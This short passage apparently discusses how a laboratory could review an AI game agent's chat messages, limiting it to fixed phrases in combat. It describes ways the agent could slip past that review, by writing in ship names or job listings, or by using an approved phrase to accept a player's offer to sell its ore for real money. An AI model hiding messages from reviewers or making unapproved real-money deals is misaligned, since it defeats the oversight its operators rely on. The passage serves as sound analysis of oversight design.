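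Approval would slow conversation, too. During a fight, a warning that arrives 15 seconds late may be useless. The laboratory could let the agent use fixed phrases in combat, such as calls for help or retreat, and require review of all other messages. Players would have fewer reasons to talk to the agent and might trust it less. This would reduce the risk but also make the agent a poor subject for research on friendship between people and AI.

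If the agent could not write freely in chat, it might use other text that players can see, such as the name of a ship or a job listing, so reviewers would have to approve that too. They would also have to monitor what players proposed to the agent. If a player offered to sell the agent's ore for real money, the agent could accept with an approved phrase such as "good idea".
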